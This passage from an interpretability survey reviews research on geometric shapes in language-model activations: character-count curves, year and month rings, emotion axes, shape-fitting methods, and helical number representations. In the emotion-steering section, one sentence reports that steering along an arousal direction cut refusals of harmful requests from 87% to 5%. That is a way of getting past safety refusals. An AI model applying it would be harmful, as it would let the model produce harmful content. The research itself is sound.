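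Gurnee and colleagues found heads in Claude that make this comparison, and call them *boundary heads*. In an archival version of the paper, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report that before the head's matrices act on them, the directions for count and line length have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and each count best matches the line length equal to it. Afterwards, the similarity reaches almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly greater line length. A randomly chosen head in the same layer produced almost no such pattern.

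The model uses several boundary heads with different offsets, because a single head's output can be nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. The heads' combined output forms a new curve for the number of characters remaining, with 92% of its variance in two dimensions.

In layers near its end, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues tested this boundary on real text, it scored a place where the line should break higher than one where it shouldn't 91% of the time.

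The model also uses several attention heads to compute the original count. In the first layer, five heads each produce outputs that lie nearly on a straight line, but the sum of their outputs is curved. These heads make a rough estimate by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correct it for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate, but probes for the count still had a typical error of about five characters.

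### Changing the count

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by removing the dimensions that contain it from one early layer. The model became much worse at predicting line breaks, but its other predictions barely changed. As a baseline, they also removed the same number of random dimensions.

They then changed the count in the aluminum example without changing the text, by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count. They did this in three early layers at the last two tokens, using a count six lower at the earlier token to keep the two consistent. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model predicted a line break. They repeated both experiments on the two dimensions for characters remaining and got similar results.

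Unlike the weekday experiments, these tested both whether the model needs the shape and whether the shape is enough to change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues also traced how particular heads compare the curves, so their study comes much closer to showing that a language model computes with a geometric shape. Its main weakness is that the replacement experiments changed only the aluminum example.

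A third test changed the text instead of using artificial activations. Some of the heads that count from the last line break also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Gurnee and colleagues predicted that inserting "@@" into ordinary text would disrupt the count. In the aluminum example, the insertion disrupted the prediction of a line break, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original text.

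They also tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, but a few, mostly related to code, had a large effect. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads generally disrupted the prediction more.

Several parts of the process remain unclear, including how the model works out the maximum line length from previous lines that differ in length. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not released its weights, but Gurnee and colleagues published diagrams of how two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 4B, process a similar prompt.

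### A curve of years with little causal support

In an earlier study, *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) found an ordered curve in GPT-2 small but could not establish that the model used it. They gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 32. They scored it by subtracting the total probability of the invalid years from that of the valid ones. The model scored 81.7% out of a possible 100%.

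Some attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where multilayer perceptrons raise the probabilities of later years. When Hanna and colleagues applied PCA to these perceptrons' input activations, the start years from 02 to 98 appeared in order along a curve. The outputs of a relevant attention head had the same structure, but those of an irrelevant one did not.

They then tried to show that the order mattered. Removing the dimensions PCA had found made little difference to the model's answers. They also erased the start year from the outputs of the attention heads using LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to read a property. The score fell only to 64.7%.

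Engels and colleagues later described the curve as U-shaped and summarised the result as showing that it is not causal. Hanna and colleagues were more cautious, saying that they had struggled to prove a causal role in their experiments and that the ordered structure may not fully explain the model's ability. Their wording fits the evidence better. The plot showed two dimensions, and if the full curve has more, as it does in Claude, removing those two could leave much of it intact. The LEACE result is stronger evidence against a causal role, but a drop of 17 percentage points suggests that the information LEACE removed had some effect.

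The model certainly uses the start year in some form. Hanna and colleagues replaced it with a year ending in 01, only in the parts of the network they had identified as responsible for the task, and the score fell to −36.6%. But those parts could use the year to look up a memorised list of later years, without using the year's position on a curve.

GPT-2's mistakes also suggest that it has no general ability to compare years. Given a sentence in which a war "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", where YY is two digits, it should predict an earlier year. Instead, it uses the same mechanism as before and predicts a later one. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

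## Emotions and dates: scoring one candidate shape against another

Engels and colleagues saw a ring in GPT-2's activations for twentieth-century years, while Modell and colleagues saw an open curve in the same activations. Scoring how well each shape fits can help settle such disagreements. Choi and Weber used scores to compare Isomap with classical MDS on emotions, which psychologists have arranged in both a circle and a V. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Happens*, chose candidate shapes in advance and measured how well activations for dates, durations and times fitted each one.

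### Two shapes for emotion

Psychologists often describe an emotion with two numbers. *Valence* is how pleasant it is, and *arousal* is how excited or activated the person feels. Anger has low valence and high arousal, while relief has high valence and low arousal. In 1980, James Russell proposed the *circumplex model*, which places emotions around a circle on these two axes, with neutral at the centre. The circle runs from excitement to calm pleasure, sadness, anger and back to excitement.

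According to Choi and Weber, psychologists have increasingly moved from arranging emotions in a circle to arranging them in a V. Strong feelings, pleasant or unpleasant, tend to come with high arousal, so neutral lies at the point of the V, with pleasant feelings along one arm and unpleasant feelings along the other. Unlike the circle, which is a ring, the V is an open curve with two ends.

### Emotions under Isomap

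Choi and Weber used GoEmotions, a collection of 58,009 Reddit comments that human raters had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". They asked Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B to choose one label for each comment and recorded the activations at every layer, averaged over all the tokens in the prompt. Gemma agreed with the human label on only about 19% of comments, and Mistral on about 14%. Choi and Weber kept only the correct answers and dropped any emotion with fewer than 100 of them, which left 20 categories for Gemma and 16 for Mistral.

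For each pair of emotions, they trained a probe to tell the two sets of activations apart and used its accuracy on new comments as the distance. This distance ranges from about 0.5, when the probe confuses the two emotions completely, to 1, when it always separates them. They applied classical MDS to the distances and compared the result with Isomap, choosing k by trustworthiness.

Classical MDS produced a V-shaped map with neutral near the point. Joy, love and gratitude lay on one arm, and sadness, anger and disgust on the other. To test the resemblance to human emotion, Choi and Weber rotated and rescaled each map to match human ratings of valence and arousal. The match was better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers, 17 of Mistral's 32 and, in a replication on the larger Llama 3 70B, 34 of 80.

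Isomap did better than classical MDS only in one dimension, where its median trustworthiness was higher by 0.16 in Gemma and 0.13 in Mistral. In two dimensions it was no better or slightly worse. The one-dimensional map ran from one arm of the V through neutral to the other arm, and Choi and Weber suggest that Isomap had unrolled the V. They conclude that the nonlinearity is modest and that linear methods remain a good approximation.

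Even this modest curvature is uncertain. Paths through Gemma's neighbour graph were 1.0 to 1.8 times as long as the straight-line distances for the middle 80% of pairs, which is one piece of evidence for it. But equidistant points also give high ratios, because a path through a third point is twice as long as the direct one. Gemma's emotions were nearly equidistant, with their variance spread over the equivalent of about 17 dimensions, out of a maximum of 19 for 20 points.

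The V may partly come from the choice of distance. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so distances level off once the probe separates two emotions perfectly. This can bend a simple order from unpleasant to pleasant into an arch with neutral in the middle, which is known as the horseshoe effect. Choi and Weber also found a V in brain recordings from 123 people, which they take as a sign of shared structure between models and humans. But they processed the recordings in much the same way, so the method could have produced the bend in both.

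Repeating the analysis with the cosine between average activations instead of accuracy again gave a significant match with the human ratings, so the probes are unlikely to have created the match. But the test gives one score for both axes together, so agreement on valence alone could make the result significant.

The study therefore doesn't support a ring of emotions, but it had little chance of finding one. A ring needs calm emotions that are far from neutral. Relief is one of the few on the GoEmotions list, and all three models gave too few correct answers for it.

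### The same comments in a circle

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, also used GoEmotions but reported a circle. For each emotion, they averaged the activations and subtracted the average for neutral comments. They asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal, then used regression to find two axes along which the 27 averages matched these ratings.

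They measured circularity by fitting a circle to the points and dividing the mean of their distances from its centre by the standard deviation of those distances. The score was 4.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Qwen3 8B and 2.8 for Qwen3 14B. Points spread evenly over a filled disc would score 2.83, so only Llama's result looks much like a ring.

The regression also pulls the emotions towards their rated positions, so if the ratings form a circle, the activations will tend to form one too. Sun and colleagues point out that the method does not guarantee this, since the ratings are for single words and the activations come from whole comments. Their axes also worked on 44,728 other words, but much better for valence (a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings) than for arousal (0.23).

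The choice of emotion words also affects the shape. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) mapped 171 emotions in a version of Gemma without chat training. The emotions on this longer list filled all four corners of the map, including calm and pleasant states such as "loving" and calm and unpleasant ones such as "depressed". More emotions fell on the negative side than the positive side, but comparison with human ratings showed that this imbalance came from the word list, not from Gemma. Having emotions in all four corners makes a V less likely, but it doesn't establish a ring, which also needs an empty middle.

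### Steering emotions

Choi and Weber report a causal test in an appendix. They took the direction that a probe used to separate joy from anger in Llama 3 70B and added it at three layers while the model followed the instruction "Write one sentence." Three people rated the valence of 80 of the resulting sentences from 1 to 10 without knowing how the model had produced them. The average was 7.3 for sentences steered towards joy and 1.1 for those steered towards anger.

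The angry sentences were also barely readable. Their coherence was 2.4, compared with 8.5 for the joyful ones, and about 40% of their recognisable words were expletives. Choi and Weber did not include unsteered sentences or a random direction for comparison, so some of the low valence may reflect damage to the model instead of anger.

They also tried to steer along the V by combining a step from the starting emotion to neutral with a step from neutral to the target. The angry sentences were no more coherent than before. We can conclude little about the V from this, because if they added both steps at the same layer, later layers received only the sum and the activation never passed through neutral.

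Sun and colleagues moved activations along their two axes and had other models rate the text from 1 to 5. Steering towards positive valence raised valence by 0.75, and steering the other way lowered it by 0.73. Both also increased arousal, by 0.49 and 0.22, as expected from a V. Steering along the arousal axis at the highest setting reduced refusals on a set of harmful requests from 87% to 5%, while nine random directions had little effect. These results are good evidence that the models use something along the two axes, but neither study tested whether they use a ring or a V.

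### Choosing the shape first

Unlike Isomap, *supervised multi-dimensional scaling* (SMDS), the method of Tiblias and colleagues, starts with a shape chosen by the researcher. It calculates the distances that shape implies and looks for a linear map that gives the activations those distances.

For example, number the dates of the year from y = 0 on 1 January to y = 1 on 31 December. If they lie on a circle of radius 1, the straight-line distance between two dates is

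d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|)).

On a line, the distance is |yᵢ − yⱼ|. For separate clusters, the distance is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different ones.

SMDS then looks for the matrix W that minimises

L = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where xᵢ is the activation for label yᵢ and the sum covers all pairs. Minimising this directly is slow, so Tiblias and colleagues use an approximation. They apply classical MDS to the ideal distances, which gives each label a position on the shape, and use regression to map the activations to these positions. For a circle, this is essentially the circular probe that Engels and colleagues used for weekdays. SMDS extends it to any shape whose distances a researcher can write down.

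To compare shapes, they calculate the *stress* on activations that they did not use for fitting:

S = Σ (|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)| − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)².

A perfect fit scores 0, and a map that sends every activation to the same point scores 1. Scoring the map on new activations guards against overfitting, which is a risk because Tiblias and colleagues used at most 500 activations per task and each activation in Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 numbers.

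### Which shapes won

The journal version, *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (2026), compares seven shapes in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Every prompt describes three people and asks about one of them. For example, one prompt begins with "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", gives dates for two other people and ends with "The first person that took a bus was". The label is the correct person's date, and the main comparison uses activations at the prompt's last token.

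A closed loop fitted dates best in all eight models. Durations best fitted a line on a logarithmic scale, where the step from a day to a week is about as long as the step from a week to a month. Tiblias and colleagues caution that this may be an artefact, because the durations they chose were spaced logarithmically. For historical events between 1900 and 2000, a semicircle fitted best in six models, and the other two almost never answered the questions correctly.

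The table gives the stress for five of the shapes in the chat-trained version of Llama 3.2 3B, converted to percentages from the logarithmic scores that Tiblias and colleagues report. Lower stress means a better fit.

| Shape | Dates | Historical events | Durations | Seasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 15.7 | 16.4 | 15.5 | 0.18 |
| Logarithmic line | 29.4 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 0.20 |
| Semicircle | 11.7 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 0.14 |
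| Circle | 10.4 | 18.1 | 15.5 | 0.15 |
| Clusters | 63.0 | 55.8 | 31.4 | 0.11 |

The logarithmic line is clearly best for durations, but the circle only narrowly beats the semicircle for dates. The difference is statistically reliable, since Tiblias and colleagues found the same best-fitting shape when they resampled the data 500 times. Still, if both shapes fit the dates well, the activations probably contain more than a flat circle, because no linear map can turn a flat circle into a semicircle. Tiblias and colleagues also suggest that a model may hold several valid shapes at once.

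Every shape fits the seasons almost perfectly, because with only four labels a linear map can place the groups almost anywhere, as with weekday centroids. The low stress shows that the activations separate the seasons, but it gives little evidence of how the seasons are arranged.

Shapes also differ in how well they fit by chance. As a control, Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels and refitted the winning shape for each task. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stress was 37% for a circle of dates, 49% for a semicircle of events and 60% for a logarithmic line of durations. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but distances on a circle vary less relative to their average, so they are easier to match by chance.

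This matters most for times of day, where a circle won in seven of the eight models. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circle's stress was 30%, not much better than the 37% it had with shuffled times. Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that they found no well-organised shape at the end of these prompts, although a clear circle was present earlier, at the token where the time appears. A fairer ranking would compare each shape with its own result on shuffled labels.

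### Does the question change the shape?

Tiblias and colleagues gave Llama similar sentences about dates, followed by different questions. At the token for the date, the activations formed a ring. At the end of the prompt, they still formed a ring when the question was who came first, but formed clusters when it was who was born in a particular season, or in a warm or cold month. The researchers interpret this as the model reshaping the ring to suit the task.

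The wording of the questions could explain the clusters more simply. A question such as "The only one born in summer is" already names the correct person's birth season. The last token can pick up the word "summer" through attention, so prompts about summer could cluster there even if the model didn't use the dates.

The ring is also an odd shape for working out who came first, because it puts 1 January and 31 December side by side, while the model has to treat them as opposite extremes. The model may copy the ring from the date token and get the order from something else in the activation.

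### Adding noise to the ring

To test whether models use these shapes, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the activation at the last token of each date or time. They did this after the first layer of Llama 3.2 3B, on the three tasks that it answered best. If ε is a list of m random numbers, the new activation is

x′ = x + W⁺ε,

where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, so the noise affects only the m dimensions that SMDS identified.

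Without noise, the model answered 81% of the date questions correctly, compared with 33% for guessing among three names. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when m was only 2. Noise in randomly chosen dimensions had no detectable effect until it covered at least 100 of the 3,072. Tiblias and colleagues plot the reduced accuracies on an axis marked from 40% to 80% but do not list the values.

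This is good evidence that the two dimensions contain information the model needs. Like ablation, the test leaves the rest of the activation in place, so it complements Engels and colleagues' weekday experiment, which tested whether the ring alone was enough. But it does not show that the circular arrangement matters. The last token of "the 16th of January" is the month, and noise in any plane that separates the months could make the model confuse them, even if they were arranged in a random order. Random dimensions are an easy comparison because almost none of them carry much information about the date. A harder comparison would add noise of the same size to other dimensions that also distinguish dates, such as those SMDS finds when the candidate shape is a line.

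The effect of the noise also depends on which token and layer it is added to. It had much less effect on questions about times of day, probably because the last token of a time such as 19:37 holds only the minutes, and the hour is usually enough to find the answer. Noise in later layers also had less effect. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that by then the model has copied the information to other tokens.

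Tiblias and colleagues' second piece of evidence is weaker. Across tasks in three chat-trained Llama models, accuracy tended to be higher when the shape fit better (rank correlation 0.51). But the tasks that name a season or a time of day in the question had both very low stress and fairly high accuracy, which could explain much of the correlation. In the three models they studied most closely, they report no correlation (−0.03). The chat-trained Qwen2.5 3B had the best-fitting circle of dates of all eight models but answered only 36% of the date questions correctly. GPT-2 similarly had a well-fitting shape for weekdays but did poorly on the weekday questions.

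### What each approach can miss

Classical MDS and Isomap don't need a list of candidate shapes, but they show whatever accounts for most of the distance between activations. A ring that accounts for only a small part can be hidden by differences in topic or wording. When Tiblias and colleagues applied PCA to activations for dates, it did not recover the circle that SMDS found.

SMDS can find such a ring because the labels determine which differences it keeps, but it can't propose a shape that nobody has specified. None of the seven candidates resembles the curve that winds through six dimensions as Claude counts characters. SMDS would still rank one of them first for that curve, perhaps the semicircle, and only a high stress would suggest that the right shape was missing. The 2025 version of the work had "Automatic Feature Manifold Discovery" in its subtitle, but the journal version calls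 the method "hypothesis-driven" and states that it tests shapes instead of discovering new ones.

The best-fitting shape can therefore change when researchers add a candidate. Earlier work had projected places onto a flat map. Tiblias and colleagues used activations for cities to compare this map with a sphere and two other shapes. In Llama 3.2 3B, the flat map had a stress of 14.5% and the sphere 10.2%, where lower stress means a better fit. The sphere fit best in all three models they tested, but a study that had tried only flat maps could have reported a reasonable fit and missed the better one.

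## Why rings can come from text statistics alone

A good fit to a circle does not explain why a model arranges the months in a ring. Small networks trained on modular addition form rings because rings help them add. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) describe a source of rings that involves no arithmetic. How often two months appear near each other in ordinary text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. For example, January and February appear together about as often as November and December do. Karkada and colleagues prove that this regularity can produce a ring in a simple model that learns only from such counts.

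### From counts to coordinates

The simple model is a *word embedding*, which gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence the word is in. The word2vec method learns these vectors by pulling together the vectors of words that often appear near each other and pushing apart those of unrelated words.

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i, and let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j appear close together. If the two words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. Karkada and colleagues measure the association between them as

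Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

This is 0 for unrelated words and 0.67 for words that appear together twice as often as chance predicts.

The argument then takes three steps:

1. Training makes the inner product of two words' vectors match their association as closely as possible. Karkada had shown in earlier work that this is a good approximation to word2vec. The eigenvectors of M therefore give the words' coordinates, much as they do in the last step of classical MDS.
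2. If the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, moving both months forward by the same amount changes nothing. Karkada and colleagues call this *translation symmetry*. Each row of the month table is then the row above it shifted by one place.
3. The eigenvectors of such a table are cosine and sine waves in pairs, as they were for Isomap's table of distances around a ring. With θᵢ = 2πi/12 for month i, its coordinates are

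√(2/12) × (√λ₁ cos θᵢ, √λ₁ sin θᵢ, √λ₂ cos 2θᵢ, √λ₂ sin 2θᵢ, …).

The first two coordinates trace a circle once a year, the next two trace another circle twice a year, and so on. The eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … set the sizes of the circles.

### Seven days, worked through

Suppose the association is 3 between a day and itself, 2 between neighbouring days, 1 between days two apart and 0 between days three apart. The scale is arbitrary, since only the pattern matters. From Monday to Sunday, Monday's row is 3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 1, 2. Multiplying it by a cosine wave that starts at 1 on Monday and completes one cycle a week gives

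3 × 1 + 2 × 2 × 0.623 + 2 × 1 × (−0.223) = 5.05.

The eigenvalue for this wave is therefore 5.05, and the matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. The waves with three cycles a week each have an eigenvalue of 0.64, and those with two cycles each have 0.31. The seventh eigenvalue, 9, belongs to the part that all the days share, which disappears when we subtract the average day. The other six add up to 12, and the ring's two coordinates account for 10.1 of that, or 84%.

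The ring has a radius of 1.20, and it reproduces most of the table by itself:

| Days apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association minus the average of 1.29 | 1.71 | 0.71 | −0.29 | −1.29 |
| Inner product on the ring alone | 1.44 | 0.90 | −0.32 | −1.30 |

This calculation produces a ring without adding days. The ring stands out because association falls with distance around the week. Symmetry alone would not be enough, because if every pair of different days had the same association, the table would still be symmetric, but the six remaining eigenvalues would all be equal and no circle would stand out.

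### Why the month ring is not flat

Karkada and colleagues counted words in 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles and found that the association between months fell roughly exponentially with the interval between them. An exponential decline makes the once-a-year circle the largest, but for twelve months the formula limits it to at most 63% of the variance among the months. The twice-a-year circle is at least half as wide as the once-a-year circle.

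The theory therefore predicts a ring that rises and falls twice as it goes around, like the edge of a Pringle crisp. This accounts for the up-and-down movement along a third axis that Modell and colleagues had seen in Mistral's month ring.

### Years: an open curve with ripples

Years do not wrap around, so the ends need separate treatment. Place the years evenly from x = −1 to x = 1, and let the association between x and x′ be e^(−|x − x′|/σ), where a larger σ means a slower decline. Karkada and colleagues show that, with many years, the coordinates are still waves:

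sin(k₁x), cos(k₂x), sin(k₃x), cos(k₄x), …

Each cosine also has its average subtracted. The variance along axis n is 2σ/(1 + σ²kₙ²), where kₙ is the wave's frequency, so higher-frequency waves have smaller amplitudes. Conditions at the two ends determine the frequencies. The first frequency, for example, satisfies k₁ = π − arctan(σk₁), so the waves no longer complete a whole number of cycles.

When σ = 2, the association between the first and last years is 37% of its maximum. The first two waves are sin(1.84x) and cos(3.19x), which together form an arch with open ends. The first four axes account for 52%, 18%, 8% and 5% of the variance.

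Diaconis and colleagues found the same two waves in their model of the horseshoe effect, where the bend appeared in a map of the data. Here the word vectors themselves bend, because training fits them to associations that level off with distance.

The third and later axes add shorter, smaller waves, which look like ripples in a three-dimensional plot. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude's curve for character counts. The waves also help explain why a linear probe can read a year from a curved arrangement, because a weighted sum of enough sine waves comes close to a straight line.

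Wikipedia embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves, except for kinks around the two world wars. Karkada and colleagues attribute the kinks to the many articles about those wars, which make the war years unlike the years around them and weaken the symmetry.

### How well the predictions match

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) repeated the month analysis on text8, a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. The average association at each interval explained 87% of the variance among pairs of months, so the symmetry is approximate but strong. On the first four axes, the embeddings matched the prediction with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months. Neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart on the main ring, compared with 30 degrees on a perfect ring.

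The word "may" is usually a verb rather than the month, so Storan and colleagues separated the two meanings before counting, and Karkada and colleagues left May out when they computed the PCA axes.

The evidence from language models is weaker. Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation at the last token. The months formed a ring and the years an open curve, both close to the predicted shapes, but the comparison is mostly visual. The activations also had patterns that the theory does not predict. For example, 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar activations because Gemma processes years one digit at a time.

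Karkada and colleagues tested a text-embedding model, EmbeddingGemma, only on 48 US states. Its main axes varied slowly across the map, as the theory predicts. Gemma 2 2B showed the same pattern after they set aside its first axis, which mainly distinguished states with two-token names, such as New York.

The theory also leaves out context. When the prompt was only the word "May", its activation stayed off the ring in every layer of Gemma. In a sentence about months, it moved towards the ring from layer to layer. A word embedding cannot do this, because it has one vector for both meanings of the word. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that average statistics of the training text also predict much of how a token's centroid changes across layers. This suggests that word statistics influence later layers as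 well as the starting vectors.

Storan and colleagues extended the argument to symmetries other than a cycle. In 371 Bach chorales, two chords appear together about equally often when both are moved up or down by the same interval. The theory predicts two interleaved circles, one for major chords and one for minor, and the chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine of 0.98.

### Erasing the month pairs

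Karkada and colleagues tested whether the ring comes only from months appearing together. They set every month–month entry in the table of associations to zero, the value for unrelated words, and computed new embeddings. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months appear together, but they did not change the text. The months still formed a ring in the right order, and the inner products between their embeddings nearly matched the original values of the erased associations.

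The ring survives because other words also carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues treat the time of year as a *latent variable*, an unobserved quantity that affects many words at once. In their model, the probability of word i at time t is

P(i | t) = Pᵢ(1 + g(t − tᵢ)),

where tᵢ is the word's own season and g is highest at zero. If words are otherwise independent, the association between two of them depends only on the distance between their seasons, so the symmetry no longer has to be an assumption.

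For example, let g be a cosine wave with height 0.8 and a period of one year. Two words from the same season then appear together 32% more often than chance, and two from opposite seasons 32% less often. With 1,000 seasonal words spread evenly over the year, the yearly wave has an eigenvalue of about 160. The twelve months alone would give an eigenvalue of only about 1.9, so erasing their 144 entries hardly affects the wave.

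The number of dimensions matters too. The table covers 25,000 words, so an embedding with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the erased entries exactly. Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions, which forces the embedding to keep patterns that many words share and drop exceptions that concern only a few.

They also tried much smaller tables. A table of the twelve months and ten seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but a table of the months and the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The seasonal words had an advantage because they had picked the most seasonal ones by their relation to the month embeddings. Randomly chosen words also improved the reconstruction as more were added, but more slowly.

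This is convincing evidence that the month ring in word embeddings reflects the seasons as a whole. The evidence is less direct for language models, because Karkada and colleagues did not train one on text without the month pairs.

### A ring that saves space

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports rings in a small network whose only task was to reproduce its input. The input was a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, each showing whether a particular common word appeared in a passage of Wikipedia text. The network compressed this list into a much shorter one and was trained to reconstruct the original from it.

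The network has fewer dimensions than words, so it cannot give every word a direction at right angles to all the others. One word's presence therefore affects how the network reconstructs others, which researchers call *interference*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already shown that networks with too few dimensions placed correlated features close together. This complicates the common view that interference is noise a network should minimise.

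Prieto and colleagues show that interference between features can help the network. The network gives "December" and "Christmas" similar directions, so "December" raises the score for "Christmas", which is often correct. If a passage names all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel because the months' directions are spread around the ring.

When the network compressed the 10,000 entries to 1,000 numbers, its twelve month directions formed a ring in calendar order. PCA on the twelve month columns of the original data also gave a ring, so the pattern was in the data before training. In a second collection of web text, the weekdays also formed a ring.

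The rings disappeared when the networks had more dimensions. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations were cyclic, the network arranged the features in a ring when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. The months also lost their ring in the Wikipedia networks as the compressed list grew longer. The first ten Roman numerals were still in order at a size where the months no longer formed a ring. A penalty on large weights, which is common in training language models, favours arrangements that exploit correlations.

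The rings in networks trained on modular addition need an explanation other than text statistics. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add modulo 113 on data in which each pair of numbers appeared only once, so there were no correlations between numbers for it to learn. The network developed sine and cosine directions because it needed them for the task. Removing those directions from the embeddings reduced accuracy from 100% to 3%, while keeping only them left accuracy at 94%.

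This contrast suggests checking whether the shape matches how often the items appear together in the training data. If the shape appears when the data has no such correlations, the task probably produced it. This check is of little help for months in a language model, because the correlations are present whether or not the model also does arithmetic on the ring.

### What the ring is evidence for

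A ring of months or weekdays is weak evidence that a model computes by rotating around it, because rings also appear in models that do no cyclic arithmetic. Word embeddings and a network that only remembers words both produce month rings, and GPT-2 has them although it does no better than chance at calendar arithmetic.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for repeating patterns in the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Every model they examined had patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and so did a simple count of how often each number appears in text. They also trained several networks on the same text and used linear probes to read a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, scored close to 0, even though its period-10 pattern was stronger.

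The two results are compatible because the pattern, like a ring of centroids, depends on averages, which hide the scatter of individual numbers. Fu and colleagues leave open whether calendar words show the same mismatch, but the weekday interventions in Mistral and Llama show that those models can use information on the ring.

Those interventions also support the main reply to this argument, that a ring's origin does not determine its use. Word statistics may explain why a model's early layers arrange the weekdays in a circle, but training also adjusts the later layers, which can learn to use whatever arrangement they receive. In Mistral, even the ring that Engels and colleagues had found from ordinary text affected the answers to calendar sums. Karkada and colleagues also think models use these shapes, and they see two related research programmes, one explaining where the shapes come from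 and the other how models use them.

Word statistics also don't fully explain where useful shapes come from. Claude represents the number of characters in a line on a curve and uses that curve, but this number is not a word, so it has no row in a table of word associations.

The reply shows that a model can use an inherited ring, but each case still needs its own causal test. A model could, for example, represent an orderly relation among months that never affects its answers. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found a clear ring at the month's token in Llama 3.1 8B but not at the point where the model computes the sum.

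## Month arithmetic in Llama: a ring at the input, base-10 addition inside

Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. It does not seem to move halfway around the ring of months. The addition still uses rings, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers better than the 12-month calendar. This account builds on earlier research into how language models represent plain numbers.

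### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked three models to add every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. Each number and answer is a single token in these models, so no model had to assemble a number from its digits.

After the first layer of GPT-J, the activations for 0 to 99 run almost evenly along their first principal component. They also contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula for the activation of a number a:

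h(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …], with one cosine and sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The matrix C sets the direction and size of each part. A line and a single circle would make a helix. With a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 would lie above one another on successive coils. The full formula has one line and four circles, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalised helix. The circle with period 2 is only two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number a. They included the period of 100 partly because it was prominent in the activations and partly because people count in base 10.

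To fit the helix, they reduced the activations to 100 principal components and used regression to find C. This is a harder test than fitting a circle to seven weekdays, because nine functions must account for 100 numbers. When they shuffled the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no effect on the model's answers.

The periods alone are weak evidence that a model adds this way, since Fu and colleagues found that models with similar periodic patterns can differ greatly in how well a probe reads a number's remainder from them. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore ran GPT-J on a sum a′ + b and replaced the activation at a′ with an estimate of the activation for a. They measured how much this raised the logit of the answer to a + b. The table gives the result at the layer where each replacement worked best.

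| Replacement | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix recovered 86% of the effect of the real activation, and most of that came from the circles. Removing the helix's dimensions from an activation harmed addition about as much as removing the whole activation. So GPT-J's addition depends on the helix, but the helix does not contain all the model's information about a number. On three other tasks, including division by 5 and multiplication by 1.5, the principal components worked better than the helix.

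### From two numbers to their sum

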